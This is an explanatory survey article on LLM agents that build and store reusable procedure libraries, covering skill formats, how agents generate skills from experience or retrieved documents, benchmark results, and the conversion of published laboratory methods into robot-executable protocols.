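# Self-extending procedure libraries for LLM agents and the checking of generated protocols

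## What a self-extending procedure library is

A self-extending procedure library is a collection of instructions that an AI agent keeps for later use and occasionally adds to by itself. The entries may be computer programs, written directions or laboratory protocols. When a new task resembles an old one, the agent picks an entry and follows it. The research is young. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, and 103 of them dated from that year.

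### Agents, retrieval and the reason for storing anything

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observation, reasoning, action and then a new observation. For example, the model receives the contents of a folder, works out what to do next, issues a command and receives the command's output. These commands can change files, send requests or, in a laboratory, move liquid.

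Some of the knowledge an agent needs is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. That knowledge is broad, but it includes nothing from after training and is often thin in specialised fields. The agent has to get the rest while it works, usually by retrieval, in which a search routine compares the task with a store of texts and puts the closest matches into the model's input. The store may hold documents, such as a software manual or the methods section of a journal article, or procedures the agent saved earlier. Retrieving a procedure is riskier than retrieving a document because the agent will run the procedure. Zhou and colleagues point out that a retrieved procedure has to work in the present situation as well as resemble the task.

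Keeping procedures saves an agent from working out the same solution again. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same common fault a hundred times and still treats the next case as new, because what it worked out is lost when the session ends. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, had an agent complete 87 tasks once each, following written instructions. A second agent then turned the record of each run into a bundle of small programs, leaving the steps that need judgment in words. In results from November 2026, repeating the same request with the bundle took 81% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at similar task scores. The savings covered the cost of making the bundles after 1.1 reuses with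 Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. An identical request is the easiest case for reuse, but Ni and colleagues also found that the bundles stayed effective when they varied the requests in controlled ways.

Jiang and colleagues put more weight on reliability. A tested procedure should be more reliable than an improvised plan, for the same reason that a tested library function is more reliable than code written on the spot. This argument applies only to procedures that have been tested. They cite results from SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks, in which human-curated procedures raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

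### Three forms of procedure

A procedure is a stored, reusable description of how to do a task, in code, plain language or both. A procedure library is the collection from which an agent picks procedures. Researchers mostly use the word "skill", but they use it loosely. Li counts six things called skills, from Python functions to adjustments of a model's parameters. In the narrower sense, a skill is a procedure for a software agent. A protocol is a procedure for a laboratory experiment and can take any form from written steps to robot commands.

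The plainest form is a function in code. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, print one that their agent wrote for making a stone shovel in the computer game Minecraft. Shortened, it runs:

```
async function craftStoneShovelWithTable(bot) {
  if (sticksCount < 2) {
    await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
  }
  await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

Most current software agents use a folder instead. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file in it, SKILL.md, with a name and a description at the top and free text below; scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. An invented example:

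```
---
name: csv-deduplication
description: Removes repeated rows from CSV files. Use when a table contains duplicate records.
---
1. Run scripts/dedupe.py on the file.
2. Compare the row counts before and after.
```

The agent loads such a folder in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each. It chooses a skill based on these short descriptions, then opens the full instructions. It opens the other files when a step requires them. The format also comes with a validation tool, which checks the header and the naming rules but not whether the instructions are correct.

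The third form is a structured laboratory protocol. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BioMARS 2.0*, built a robotic cell-culture system in which an LLM translates published methods into calls to 13 laboratory functions. One instruction they worked with was "Medium is changed every other day", medium being the nutrient liquid in which cells grow. The system turned it into three calls, given here with simplified arguments:

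```
remove_liquid(dish R23)
transfer_liquid_between_workstations(bottle R8 -> dish R23, "LIF + 2i medium", volume: null)
incubate_container(dish R23)
```

That sentence leaves out how much old medium to remove, how much fresh medium to add and of which kind, and when to stop the changes. A person at the bench fills these gaps without noticing them. The system left the volume as "null" because the source gave no figure. Other gaps are filled less visibly. In this function catalogue, a removal call with no amount takes out all the liquid, so an omission in the source can become a complete change of medium where the laboratory meant to replace half. When Qiu and colleagues ran the same step with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the output had the right three operations but the wrong medium.

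A structured protocol can also multiply an error before anyone reuses it. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that expands one written step, adding 100 microlitres of blue dye to every occupied well of a plate, into 17 separate transfers. A wrong volume in that step would make all 17 transfers wrong.

### The parts of a procedure

Jiang and colleagues define a skill, in the broad sense that covers all three forms, as a four-part object S = (C, π, T, R). They adapt this definition from reinforcement learning, where an "option" is a course of action with a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. Here are the four parts, each illustrated with the medium change.

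| Part | What it does | In the medium change |
|---|---|---|
| C, applicability condition | Takes the current observation and goal; returns 1 if the procedure fits, 0 if not | These cells are in culture and two days have passed |
| π, policy | Takes the observation and the history so far; returns the next action, or a call to another procedure | Remove, transfer, incubate |
| T, termination condition | Returns 1 when the procedure has finished, in success or in failure | The dish is back in the incubator with fresh medium |
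| R, interface | Gives the name, inputs and outputs through which other programs call it | change_medium(dish, medium, volume) |

A procedure needs all four parts. Without C, the agent has no rule for when to use it. Without T, the caller has no signal for when to continue. Without R, no other program can call it, and without π, there is only a label. The definition also distinguishes procedures from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with no sequence of its own, a plan applies to only one task, and a memory in the ordinary sense records what happened rather than how to act.

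The cell-culture sentence is incomplete under this scheme. "Every other day" belongs to C, "changed" only hints at π, and someone or something has to supply the rest. In SKILL.md, the description field serves as C and the body holds π, but there is no field for T, so a skill's author may never write down what counts as finished.

Four parts are enough to describe a library that never changes. For libraries that do change, Li's *They Are Not Static* adds three more, making S = (C, π, T, R, φ, ν, ≺). The edit operator φ produces a revised candidate. The verification predicate ν returns 1 if the candidate may enter the library and 0 if not; any check that does this job is an admission check. The lineage relation ≺ records which version replaced which. The later, peer-reviewed version of the survey presents this notation more modestly, as a shared vocabulary for comparing systems. That seems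 right, since the notation proves nothing but helps show what a system lacks. For example, an agent that saves whatever it writes has no real admission check, because its ν always returns 1.

### How a library changes

L(t) denotes the library at step t, including all its procedures and records such as how often the agent has used each one. An update changes L(t) into L(t+1). It is triggered by an event such as a finished task, a failure or a timer, and evidence such as a score, an error message or a user's correction determines which edits to try. Li names ten kinds of edit, four of which explain most of how a library changes.

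Adding inserts a new procedure, such as the first version of change_medium with its blank volume. Refining changes a procedure's content but not its interface, so a scientist can supply the missing volume without changing the programs that call change_medium. Merging combines overlapping procedures, such as change_medium and a near-identical refresh_medium that the agent wrote from another article. Pruning removes or quarantines a procedure, such as a version with the wrong medium. Each edit produces a candidate, S*. If ν(S*) = 1, the candidate goes into L(t+1) and ≺ records what it replaces; otherwise the old version stays.

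Retrieval changes what the model sees during one task, while an update changes what the agent can retrieve in every later task. Only adding procedures is not a sound update policy, since Li interprets the evidence as showing that search in an unsorted library starts to deteriorate at roughly a hundred procedures.

### Where new procedures come from

An agent can write a procedure from its own experience, from the model's memory or from documents that it retrieves. (People write procedures too, and theirs are the usual standard of comparison.)

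Experience means the commands, results and errors recorded in earlier runs. A procedure drawn from experience is based on something that actually happened, but it requires a run worth learning from and is tied to the circumstances of that run. The founding example dates from 2023, when Wang and colleagues connected GPT-4 to Minecraft and had it propose its own tasks, write code for each, run the code and revise it after errors. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether each task had succeeded. If it had, the system stored the code in the library under a description of its purpose, and the agent retrieved the five closest matches for each later task. Writing, checking, storing and retrieving remain the core of the pattern. The library helped unevenly. Across three runs each, the agent reached iron tools after an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without it, but stone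 tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without. The benefit was clearer in a fresh world with unfamiliar tasks, where the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts with the library, after an average of 19 rounds, and in two of three without it, after an average of 36.

A model that writes a procedure from memory uses only what it learned in training. This takes almost no effort, but leaves no source to check the result against. Documents supply that source, along with knowledge the model may lack. *SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two approaches in a pilot study, using skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to produce skills for the same tasks with and without web access. Averaged over four combinations of agent and model, agents scored 1.4 points lower with skills written without the web than with no skill at all, and 5.5 points higher with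 skills written with it. The better web-assisted tool still trailed skills curated by people by about 14 points. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written from memory alone can help some models, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points but raising GPT 5.2's by 7.2.

The sources mix within a single procedure. An agent may take "every other day" from an article and, finding no volume there, supply one from memory. Both then appear in the same format and sound equally certain, so telling them apart later requires provenance, a record of the source, model, checks and people behind each part.

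### Why a stored error differs from a wrong answer

A wrong answer causes harm only once if nobody stores it. Suppose a laboratory keeps four dishes for thirty days and changes their medium every other day, which makes 15 changes per dish and 60 in total. Suppose also that the agent gets the procedure wrong 5% of the times it works one out.

Working the procedure out afresh for every change gives an expected 60 × 0.05 = 3 bad changes, if the errors are independent. Working it out once and storing it also gives an expected 3, because there is a 5% chance that all 60 changes are bad. The standard deviation, however, rises from 1.7 bad changes to 13.1. Working afresh, the laboratory has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of at least one bad change and practically no chance of 60. With the stored procedure, it has a 95% chance of no bad changes and a 5% chance of giving every dish the wrong treatment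 for a month. Scattered errors are also easier to spot, since the affected dish does worse than its neighbours. When all four dishes get the same wrong medium, none stands out, and the agreement between runs can look like evidence that the procedure is correct.

Assuming that errors are independent makes an agent that works out each procedure afresh look better than it is, because a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it with or without a library. Storage still matters when the model is replaced with a better one. The replacement may cure the misconception, but it will not by itself correct the procedures the old model stored.

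The same calculation shows the benefit of checking procedures before storing them. Suppose an admission check stops four of every five faulty procedures and rejects no sound ones. The faulty procedures it accepts are its false passes. One check then reduces the share of faulty procedures among those admitted from 5% to about 1%, and the expected number of bad changes from 3 to about 0.6. The agent that starts from scratch each time would need 60 checks to get the same reduction.

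*SkillCraft* (March 2026) reports that agents in its tests used each stored skill an average of 2.3 to 3.0 times on easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times on hard ones. Agents also reuse skills across tasks. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) reports that an agent operating the image editor GIMP fetched at least one skill in 82.4% of valid runs, and that 43.3% of the fetches returned a skill created for a different task. At that rate, if a faulty procedure were fetched 60 times, about 26 of those fetches would be for tasks other than the one that produced it. Agents don't necessarily follow the procedures they fetch, so this estimate overstates the harm by an unknown amount.

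There is good evidence that stored errors spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent that stored its own imperfect trajectories did worse from early on than one whose memory held the correct ones. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes later tasks reusing the flawed logic of an incorrect skill, so that a local mistake became a pattern across the whole sequence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two stages. An error propagates when it affects later behaviour, and it reproduces when the agent draws a new rule from that behaviour and stores it too. If each faulty procedure led to half of another on average, one original would result in a total of two, counting itself (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). At an average of one or more, the total would grow without limit. Deleting the original leaves its descendants in the library, and nobody can identify them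 without a lineage record.

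## Turning retrieved documents into software procedures

An agent builds a procedure from documents when it has a task and nothing in its library fits. It searches, chooses sources, extracts a method, plans and writes the procedure, describes when it applies, and files it for later tasks. One task in the benchmark *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a procedure can help. The agent gets river-flow records from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. Agents passed 68.5% of the time with a human-written skill that named the distribution the USGS uses, the Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for fitting it. This information was public and brief, but the agents without the skill didn't use it.

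### Noticing that nothing fits

A library search always returns a nearest match, however poor, so the agent needs a way to decide when that match is too poor to use. Agents are not good at this without help. In the first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, Li and colleagues observed that models given manufacturing and financial tasks often did not recognise that they needed specialised knowledge, and used general-purpose methods instead.

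The cheapest rule is a fixed cut-off on similarity. It is easy to inspect, but the right cut-off may differ from one field to another. Asking a language model to decide is more flexible, though the model may share the blind spot. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, had the agent learn the rule from its own record. Their agent first looks for a stored workflow that matches the task. If it finds none and the task looks complex, it writes a short request for each tool it needs and compares the request with the tools it knows. Four numbers summarise the comparison: how well the best known tool fits, how far it leads the runner-up, how well its scientific description matches the request, and how often trying unknown tools has worked before. The agent can then use a known tool or try an unknown one. It picks the action *a* with the larger value of

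θₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

where x is the list of four numbers. The first term predicts success, using weights θₐ fitted to earlier successes and failures. The second is a bonus for inexperience. The matrix Aₐ grows each time the agent takes action *a*, so the bonus shrinks in situations where the agent has often taken it. In a simplified case with one feature fixed at 1, A starting at 1 and α = 0.8, the bonus after n trials is 0.8/√(1 + n). That is 0.8 at the start and 0.2 after 15 trials.

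In results from July 2026, this agent answered 64.3% of the questions on a scientific tool-use benchmark correctly with GPT-5.4-mini, against 52.2% for the best rival method. With Gemini 3 Flash, the scores were 67.3% and 57.7%. The learned rule also worked better than a fixed cut-off or a language model's judgment. However, the researchers created the "unknown" tools by leaving half of an existing collection out of the agent's index. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn when to look beyond its library, but the agent did not have to write anything it could not find.

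Another option is to wait for a failure before searching. *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for chemistry and materials science that first checks its memory of earlier solutions. If the task looks easy or resembles an old one, a quick solver writes and runs code. If that code produces an error, the task goes to a slower solver that searches the web. Hard tasks go directly to the slower solver. This avoids a search whenever the quick attempt succeeds, but it misses mistakes that raise no error, such as using the wrong distribution in a flood analysis.

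A reviewer can catch some of these silent failures. *STELLA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research tasks among four agents: a manager that plans, a developer that runs code, a critic and a tool creator. In the paper's example, the system looks for the cause of resistance to chemotherapy. The developer's first analysis shows which genes changed, but the critic notes that it has not found the gene controlling the others. The manager then asks the tool creator for a program that simulates the effect of disturbing genes, which points to the gene MTF1. The system stores the new program in its Tool Ocean, alongside database queries and interfaces to models such as AlphaFold 3, and saves the sequence of steps in a Template Library as a plan for similar questions.

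The evidence that STELLA's growing collections help is weak. In results from July 2025, with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 14% to 26% on 50 biomedical exam questions and from about 52% to 63% on questions about the research literature as the budget grew from one trial to nine. Jin and colleagues interpret these gains as learning from experience, but extra attempts often help even an agent that stores nothing. The paper does not report how many tools the system added or how it performed with its collections frozen.

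### Searching and choosing sources

Yan and colleagues' OpenSkill starts with only a task description and the task's working files. One model reads the description and a preview of the files, then writes a single research query asking for function signatures, default settings, working code and common pitfalls. The model is instructed to leave out the solution approach, and a filter deletes the benchmark's name so that the search cannot lead to published answers.

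The query goes to a commercial "deep research" agent from Google, which spends about eight minutes searching, reading and summarising, then returns one background document and a list of web addresses. A single request can cover a lot of material, but the service itself separates good sources from bad ones. CASCADE does more of this work within its own system. A researcher model searches the web, extracts code examples from the pages it finds and drafts a solution from them. This preserves the original code, including settings that a summary might drop.

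The kind of source also matters. Official documentation should be the best authority on how a function behaves, while a code repository shows a working implementation of a method. A search may also find a finished skill. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in 2026. Reusing one is quick, but the average public skill scored only 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that web sources can be noisy, outdated or contradictory, and that a system like theirs needs source validation and provenance tracking. The pipeline they describe keeps the sources' addresses but has no separate step for rejecting a source. The list of addresses also does not show which page a particular line of the finished skill came from.

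OpenSkill then runs another search, this time for facts to test the skill against. It asks for four kinds:

- values that someone could calculate by hand for a small input
- fixed properties of a dataset, such as its number of rows
- ways to cross-check a result with a different tool
- published examples with known inputs and outputs

For the flood task, a useful fact would be a published flood estimate for one well-studied station. A separate model session turns such facts into tests.

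OpenSkill keeps the two searches separate because a wrong page could otherwise supply both the method and the expected answer, and the skill would pass. To reduce overlap, it shows the second search the first 4,000 characters of the background document with an instruction not to repeat them. The two results are still not independent, even though they differ, because both searches draw on the web and an error copied across many pages can appear in both.

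### Extracting a method and planning the skill

A planning model divides OpenSkill's background document into one to four skills. It gives each skill a name, a responsibility and key functions, and lists the sections of the document the skill depends on. Those sections become the skill's reference material. If the program cannot match the section headings, it attaches the whole document.

SkillsBench offers some support for keeping the plan small. In its later version, with 87 tasks, human-written skills raised pass rates by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 points on tasks with two or three, but only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Grouped by the length of the instructions, the gains were 19.0 points for compact, 21.5 for standard, 14.5 for detailed and 0.7 for comprehensive. These figures compare different tasks, and only five tasks had comprehensive instructions, so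 they do not prove that cutting a long skill would improve it. They are still a reason not to paste a research report into SKILL.md.

Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks on which human-written skills helped most, and their findings suggest what to keep when condensing a document into a procedure. The useful content was specific: a runnable script with sensible default values, the right data source and its formatting quirks, the exact output format, or a property that a correct result must have. General explanation helped less, presumably because the models' training already covered it. The benchmark's tests check some of the useful details, so this is partly advice on passing tests. But laboratories and companies usually have required formats too, and a model can't infer them on its own.

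### Writing it

The agent can write new code from a description of the method or wrap existing code. Wrapping makes sense when a scientific article comes with a working repository, because the repository settles many details that the text leaves open. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, built ToolMaker to do this. A user supplies a one-sentence task description, the repository's address and a list of inputs with an example value for each. ToolMaker then works in two stages.

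In the first stage, an agent starts with an almost empty Docker container, an isolated software environment that other machines can reproduce. The agent downloads the repository, reads the documentation, and installs the software and model files the code needs. ToolMaker saves a snapshot of the installed state and records every command that changes the container, so the finished tool comes with a script for rebuilding its environment.

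In the second stage, an agent explores the repository, and the model plans and writes a Python function. ToolMaker runs the function on the example input, and the model judges whether the result is plausible and checks the output for signs of an error. If the run fails, an agent inspects the intermediate files to diagnose the cause, and the model rewrites the function. Before the next run, ToolMaker restores the snapshot so leftovers from a failed attempt cannot make the next one appear to work. It also carries forward a short summary of each attempt.

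With GPT-4o, ToolMaker produced 12 correct tools out of 15, at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. OpenHands, a general coding agent, produced three. Much of the difference came from installation. OpenHands's installation scripts failed for seven of the 15 tools, so its functions for those tools never ran. The researchers had chosen repositories they could install themselves, which makes the benchmark easier than an arbitrary selection of published code.

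Wölflein and colleagues also tested whether the article itself helped. Adding a summary of it left the number of correct tools about the same, at 11, but reduced the average number of actions from 21.8 to 18.1. For a tool that trains a classifier on pathology slides, the number fell from 33 to 15. That tool has to extract features from the images before training, and the summary may have spared the agent from learning this through failed runs. The text therefore seems to save effort more than it improves the result when working code exists, but without a repository the agent has to get the whole method from the text.

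*SkillSmith* (2026) has a large model attempt sample tasks before writing a skill, because a model that writes one directly from a task description may invent rules or miss unwritten steps. The model receives an evaluator's feedback, writes a report on each attempt and then drafts the skill. This method requires sample tasks and an evaluator, and a new problem may have neither.

OpenSkill tries to get some of the same benefit without an evaluator. When a skill's output fails the system's own tests, a small model classifies the failure as a bug or a knowledge gap. In the flood task, a misspelled column name would be a bug, while not knowing which distribution to fit would be a gap. The writing agent gets the test feedback in both cases, but for a gap OpenSkill also runs a new search about the failure and adds what it finds. It allows three such searches per task and lists the topics already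 searched to avoid repeating them. If the classifier breaks down, the system assumes a bug. That saves a search, but if the real problem is missing knowledge, the agent may use its remaining attempts to rewrite code that still relies on the wrong fact.

Creating the skills for one task with Claude Opus 4.6 took about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens. The two initial searches took about ten of those minutes, but writing, running and repairing the skills used nearly all the tokens. Yan and colleagues estimated the search tokens from the length of the results, so the count excludes any tokens the search service used internally.

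### Describing when it applies, and filing it

Even a correct skill can do harm when an agent uses it in the wrong place. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did worse with human-written skills than with none. Li and colleagues traced the losses to skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method, displaced a better approach the model would otherwise have taken, or led it to software it could not debug. These skills gave one correct method but no limits on when to use it and no simpler fallback. Li and colleagues propose that the SKILL.md header include the expected cost, the limits of applicability and a lightweight alternative.

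Skills drawn from documents may be especially prone to this problem. A tutorial shows a method on an example where it works, and its author has little reason to list the cases where it doesn't. The agent has to work out those limits itself or search for them in other sources.

The description also determines whether a later agent finds the skill at all. Here are two invented descriptions of the flood skill:

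```
Helps with hydrology data.

Estimates flood return periods from USGS streamflow records
with the Log-Pearson Type III distribution. Use to find
stations at risk of flooding. Needs several years of data.
```

The longer description gives an agent enough information to accept or reject the skill without opening it. Li and colleagues recommend making descriptions specific enough for an agent to recognise a match on its first scan. Their advice comes from tests that supplied relevant skills with each task. In a large shared library, a description that fits one task too closely could hide the skill from related tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence on skills comes from such hand-picked pairings, while a deployed agent chooses from whatever its library contains. Its planned comparison includes automatic selection from an installed library, but as of November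 2026 it had published only its design and tasks.

The simplest way to store new skills is in a catalogue, as in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), where the system checks each skill before registering it. A catalogue is easy to build and inspect, but it gets longer with every addition. SciToolAgent-Evo uses a graph, in which links between tools help the agent assemble a chain of tools. After an unknown tool runs successfully, the agent uses the record of the run to fill in the tool's description, including its inputs, outputs and suitable scientific uses, and adds the tool to the graph.

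When Tang and colleagues stopped the agent from ever adding tools to the graph, its overall score with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 67.2% to 51.5%. Blocking additions only during the test phase lowered it to 63.7%, so most of the benefit came from tools the agent had added during its earlier training tasks. Removing the stored workflows lowered the score by only 3.2 points.

CASCADE also stores its solutions for reuse in a memory that combines text search with a graph. Zhou and colleagues classify it as a system that accumulates skills without revising them. They add that how skills are later selected can determine whether a growing library helps or harms the agent.

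### How much the documents help

Yan and colleagues tested OpenSkill on SkillsBench in June 2026. The table gives average pass rates on the hidden tests. The third row shows the best method without web retrieval, which was Anthropic's Skill Creator for Opus and a structured reasoning prompt for GPT.

| Source of the skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Model's memory, one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
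| Best automated method without retrieval | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| People | 44.5% | 44.8% |

OpenSkill performs nearly as well as the human-written skills on average, but this is weaker evidence of reusable knowledge than it seems. It builds new skills for each task, refines the scripts until they produce good output for that task, and is then tested on the same task. OpenSkill's skills did not have to be general, whereas the SkillsBench rules forbid human authors from including a task's file names, values or exact command sequences. Yan and colleagues found that skills made with Opus 4.6 also helped weaker models, but on the same tasks. According to their audit, the system could also use one pass/fail signal from the hidden tests when requesting deeper tests of its own, so it was not completely separated from the answers.

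Results differ widely between fields, which the averages don't show. In health tasks, OpenSkill raised Opus from 24.8% to 69.6%, while GPT scored 27.9% with it and 29.2% without. GPT scored 90.0% on the same tasks with human-written skills, so it could use the right instructions when given them. These figures are noisy because there are fewer than eight tasks per field on average, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the 62-point gap between GPT's scores with OpenSkill and with human-written skills.

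In manufacturing, OpenSkill scored zero with both models. Human-written skills raised Opus to 46.7%, so useful instructions existed, but the retrieval pipeline failed to produce them. GPT stayed at zero with the human-written skills but reached 11.1% with skills written from its own memory. In one SkillsBench manufacturing task, agents had to schedule jobs around machine maintenance, and the human-written skill explained how to express the constraints and configure the solver. OpenSkill may have lacked this kind of guidance, because a search can easily find the solver's manual, but documents may not explain how to get from the manual to a correct formulation of the problem.

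The most direct test of OpenSkill's parts used SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems such as identifying a spy. Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skills and 74.5% with a skill built without retrieval or self-built tests. Adding retrieval raised the second score to 80.6%, adding the tests raised it to 80.8%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. Retrieval therefore mostly repaired the damage from a poor skill. The full system beat the agent with no skills by 1.1 points, and retrieval alone did not beat it. However, one would expect documents to help little with social reasoning.

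Huang and colleagues assembled 116 problems in chemistry and materials science to test CASCADE. Some involve software too new for most models' training data or documentation that is out of date. In results from December 2025, GPT-5 solved 35.4% with one attempt at writing code. A simple system with web search and repeated debugging solved 89.7%, and CASCADE's slower solver solved 93.3%. That solver searches the web, runs its draft and, if the draft fails, starts three debugging agents with different strategies. A final agent chooses the best result.

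For GPT-5, ordinary search and debugging accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the elaborate design added less than four points. Weaker models gained more from the design. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 40.5% with plain search and debugging to 62.8% with the design. The experiment does not separate the effects of search and debugging. Huang and colleagues also switched off CASCADE's memory for it, so the scores measure how well the agent can acquire a method but not how much it gains from storing one.

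The SkillAlchemy pilot described earlier is probably the best measure of retrieval alone, and web access added about seven points there. That is close to the six points on SocialMaze and to OpenSkill's lead of nearly nine points over methods without retrieval, although OpenSkill's tests also contributed to its lead. The benefit could be much larger on tasks like CASCADE's, where the model lacks basic facts about the software.

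The later SkillsBench results seem to strengthen the case against writing skills from memory. One session wrote skills with Anthropic's skill-writing guide, and a fresh session then tried to use them.

| Agent and model | No skills | Written from memory | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

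Li and colleagues' audit of individual runs only partly supports the idea that these models lacked knowledge and that retrieval would supply it. In one task, a generated skill specified millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan and included a thousandfold conversion. Both solving runs used the conversion without checking it and produced a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the case is better evidence of unchecked reuse than of a wrong fact. A search for the file's documentation might have settled the unit before the skill was written.

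Other failures had little to do with knowledge. Claude Code sometimes used up its run writing the skill and never produced an answer. Codex and Gemini CLI never opened or mentioned the generated skills in ten of twelve audited runs, though the overall share may be lower because Li and colleagues selected extreme cases for the audit. Better sources can correct the units in a skill, but they don't help if the agent never opens it. An unread skill should not by itself push a score below the baseline, so part of the drop remains unexplained.

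## Turning published methods into protocols a laboratory can run

A software agent can run a draft procedure, read the error message and try again within seconds, but an agent that tests a bad laboratory protocol may spoil weeks of cell culture before anyone notices a problem. Published methods also leave out steps because scientists write them for trained colleagues, who know that a dish goes back into the incubator after a medium change. Systems that turn these methods into robot actions therefore tend to work in stages, each producing a result that a person or a program can inspect before any equipment moves.

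### The layers between an aim and a moving robot

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, divide the work into layers. A scientific aim becomes a protocol, then a standard operating procedure (SOP), then a device workflow and finally device code. An SOP is a protocol for one laboratory, with exact volumes, containers, times and acceptance criteria. Device code is the set of commands that a particular instrument executes. The table follows the earlier medium-change example through these layers, with invented volumes and positions.

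| Layer | What someone has to decide | In the medium change |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the experiment should achieve | Keep mouse stem cells from specialising |
| Protocol | Biological logic, origin of each sample, timing, quality controls | Replace the medium with fresh LIF + 2i medium every other day |
| SOP | Volumes, concentrations, containers, incubation conditions, acceptance criteria | Replace 1 ml of the 2 ml in the dish; reject the dish if the medium is cloudy |
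| Device workflow | Which machine does what, and in which order | Incubator to pipetting station, remove, add, back to incubator |
| Device code | Positions, wells, pipette movements, the manufacturer's commands | Pick up a 1 ml tip, draw 1,000 µl at position 4, and so on |

The protocol specifies which medium the cells need but not how much, which depends on the dish. The SOP specifies the amount but not whether a person or a robot does the work. The workflow assigns the work to machines and puts their movements in order. In the format that *PRISM* (2026) uses, for example, the instruction "run PCR" (copy DNA by repeated heating and cooling) becomes a sequence of robot movements, plate transfers and device operations. Tip sizes and well positions appear only in the device code. Lower layers cannot correct an error made higher up, so if the SOP names the wrong medium, even flawless device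 code will deliver the wrong medium.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) show roughly how much protocol authors leave out. In *ProtoAct*, they spelled out by hand everything a robot would have to do to carry out 22 public cell-culture protocols with 103 written steps. This produced 910 physical subtasks and 962 function calls, or about nine calls per written step. They also had to add 258 conditions that must hold before the robot may continue. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the work, but most of the actions were clearly not written out in sentences of their own.

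Protocol steps expand further when they are translated into device commands. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ELISA, a test that uses antibodies to measure proteins in the small wells of a plate. On their robot, washing a plate four times takes 34 device commands, and one optical reading takes 12. A language model interprets the text and separates the steps for a person from the steps for the instrument. Ordinary software then writes the commands using fixed rules, which determine, for instance, when to change pipette tips and which neighbouring wells the four-channel pipette can fill at once.

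With this division of labour, the model never writes a device command, so it cannot invent one, but it can still misread the text. Choi and colleagues scored the translations of 30 ELISA protocols from 0 to 1, counting parameters and device commands and subtracting points for surplus ones. In June 2026, before any correction, GPT-5 scored 0.998, GPT-4.1 scored 0.931, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 0.2 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.069. The two low scores are probably due in part to the expansion of steps into commands, since a model that overlooks one washing step loses all 34 commands it expands into.

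### From a literature search to a written protocol

BioMARS 2.0, the cell-culture system that Qiu and colleagues described in November 2026, covers the upper layers. It first extracts the aim and constraints, such as the species and cell line, from the user's request. It then adds the laboratory's own documents and safety requirements, and lists unconfirmed information separately.

A research stage then searches the literature databases PubMed and Semantic Scholar, the protocol collection protocols.io, and manufacturers' and other official technical pages. It removes duplicates and picks one primary source by comparing the starting material, the requested operation and the intended product. Matching on wording alone could select the wrong method, because a method for human cells can read much like one for mouse cells. Relying mainly on one article reduces the risk of combining incompatible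 steps from different methods, though gaps in that article then carry over to the protocol.

The planning stage divides the article at its headings and sorts the content into five "evidence views": operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting. It separately stores the day of the experiment, how long a step lasts and how often a step repeats. Each operation and each time value has a supporting quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the article. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood.

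The model uses the five views to build a plan of modules, time points and steps. The plan labels alternative experimental routes separately, puts reagent preparation before the step that needs the reagent, and includes the source sentences for every step. Once the plan is complete, the model writes the protocol one step at a time, and a program assembles the text in the order of the plan.

Finally, rule-based software compares the text with the plan to find missing, repeated or reordered steps and changed numbers. An operation that the planning model left out is missing from both the plan and the text, so this comparison cannot detect it. A person must approve the protocol before the laboratory uses it.

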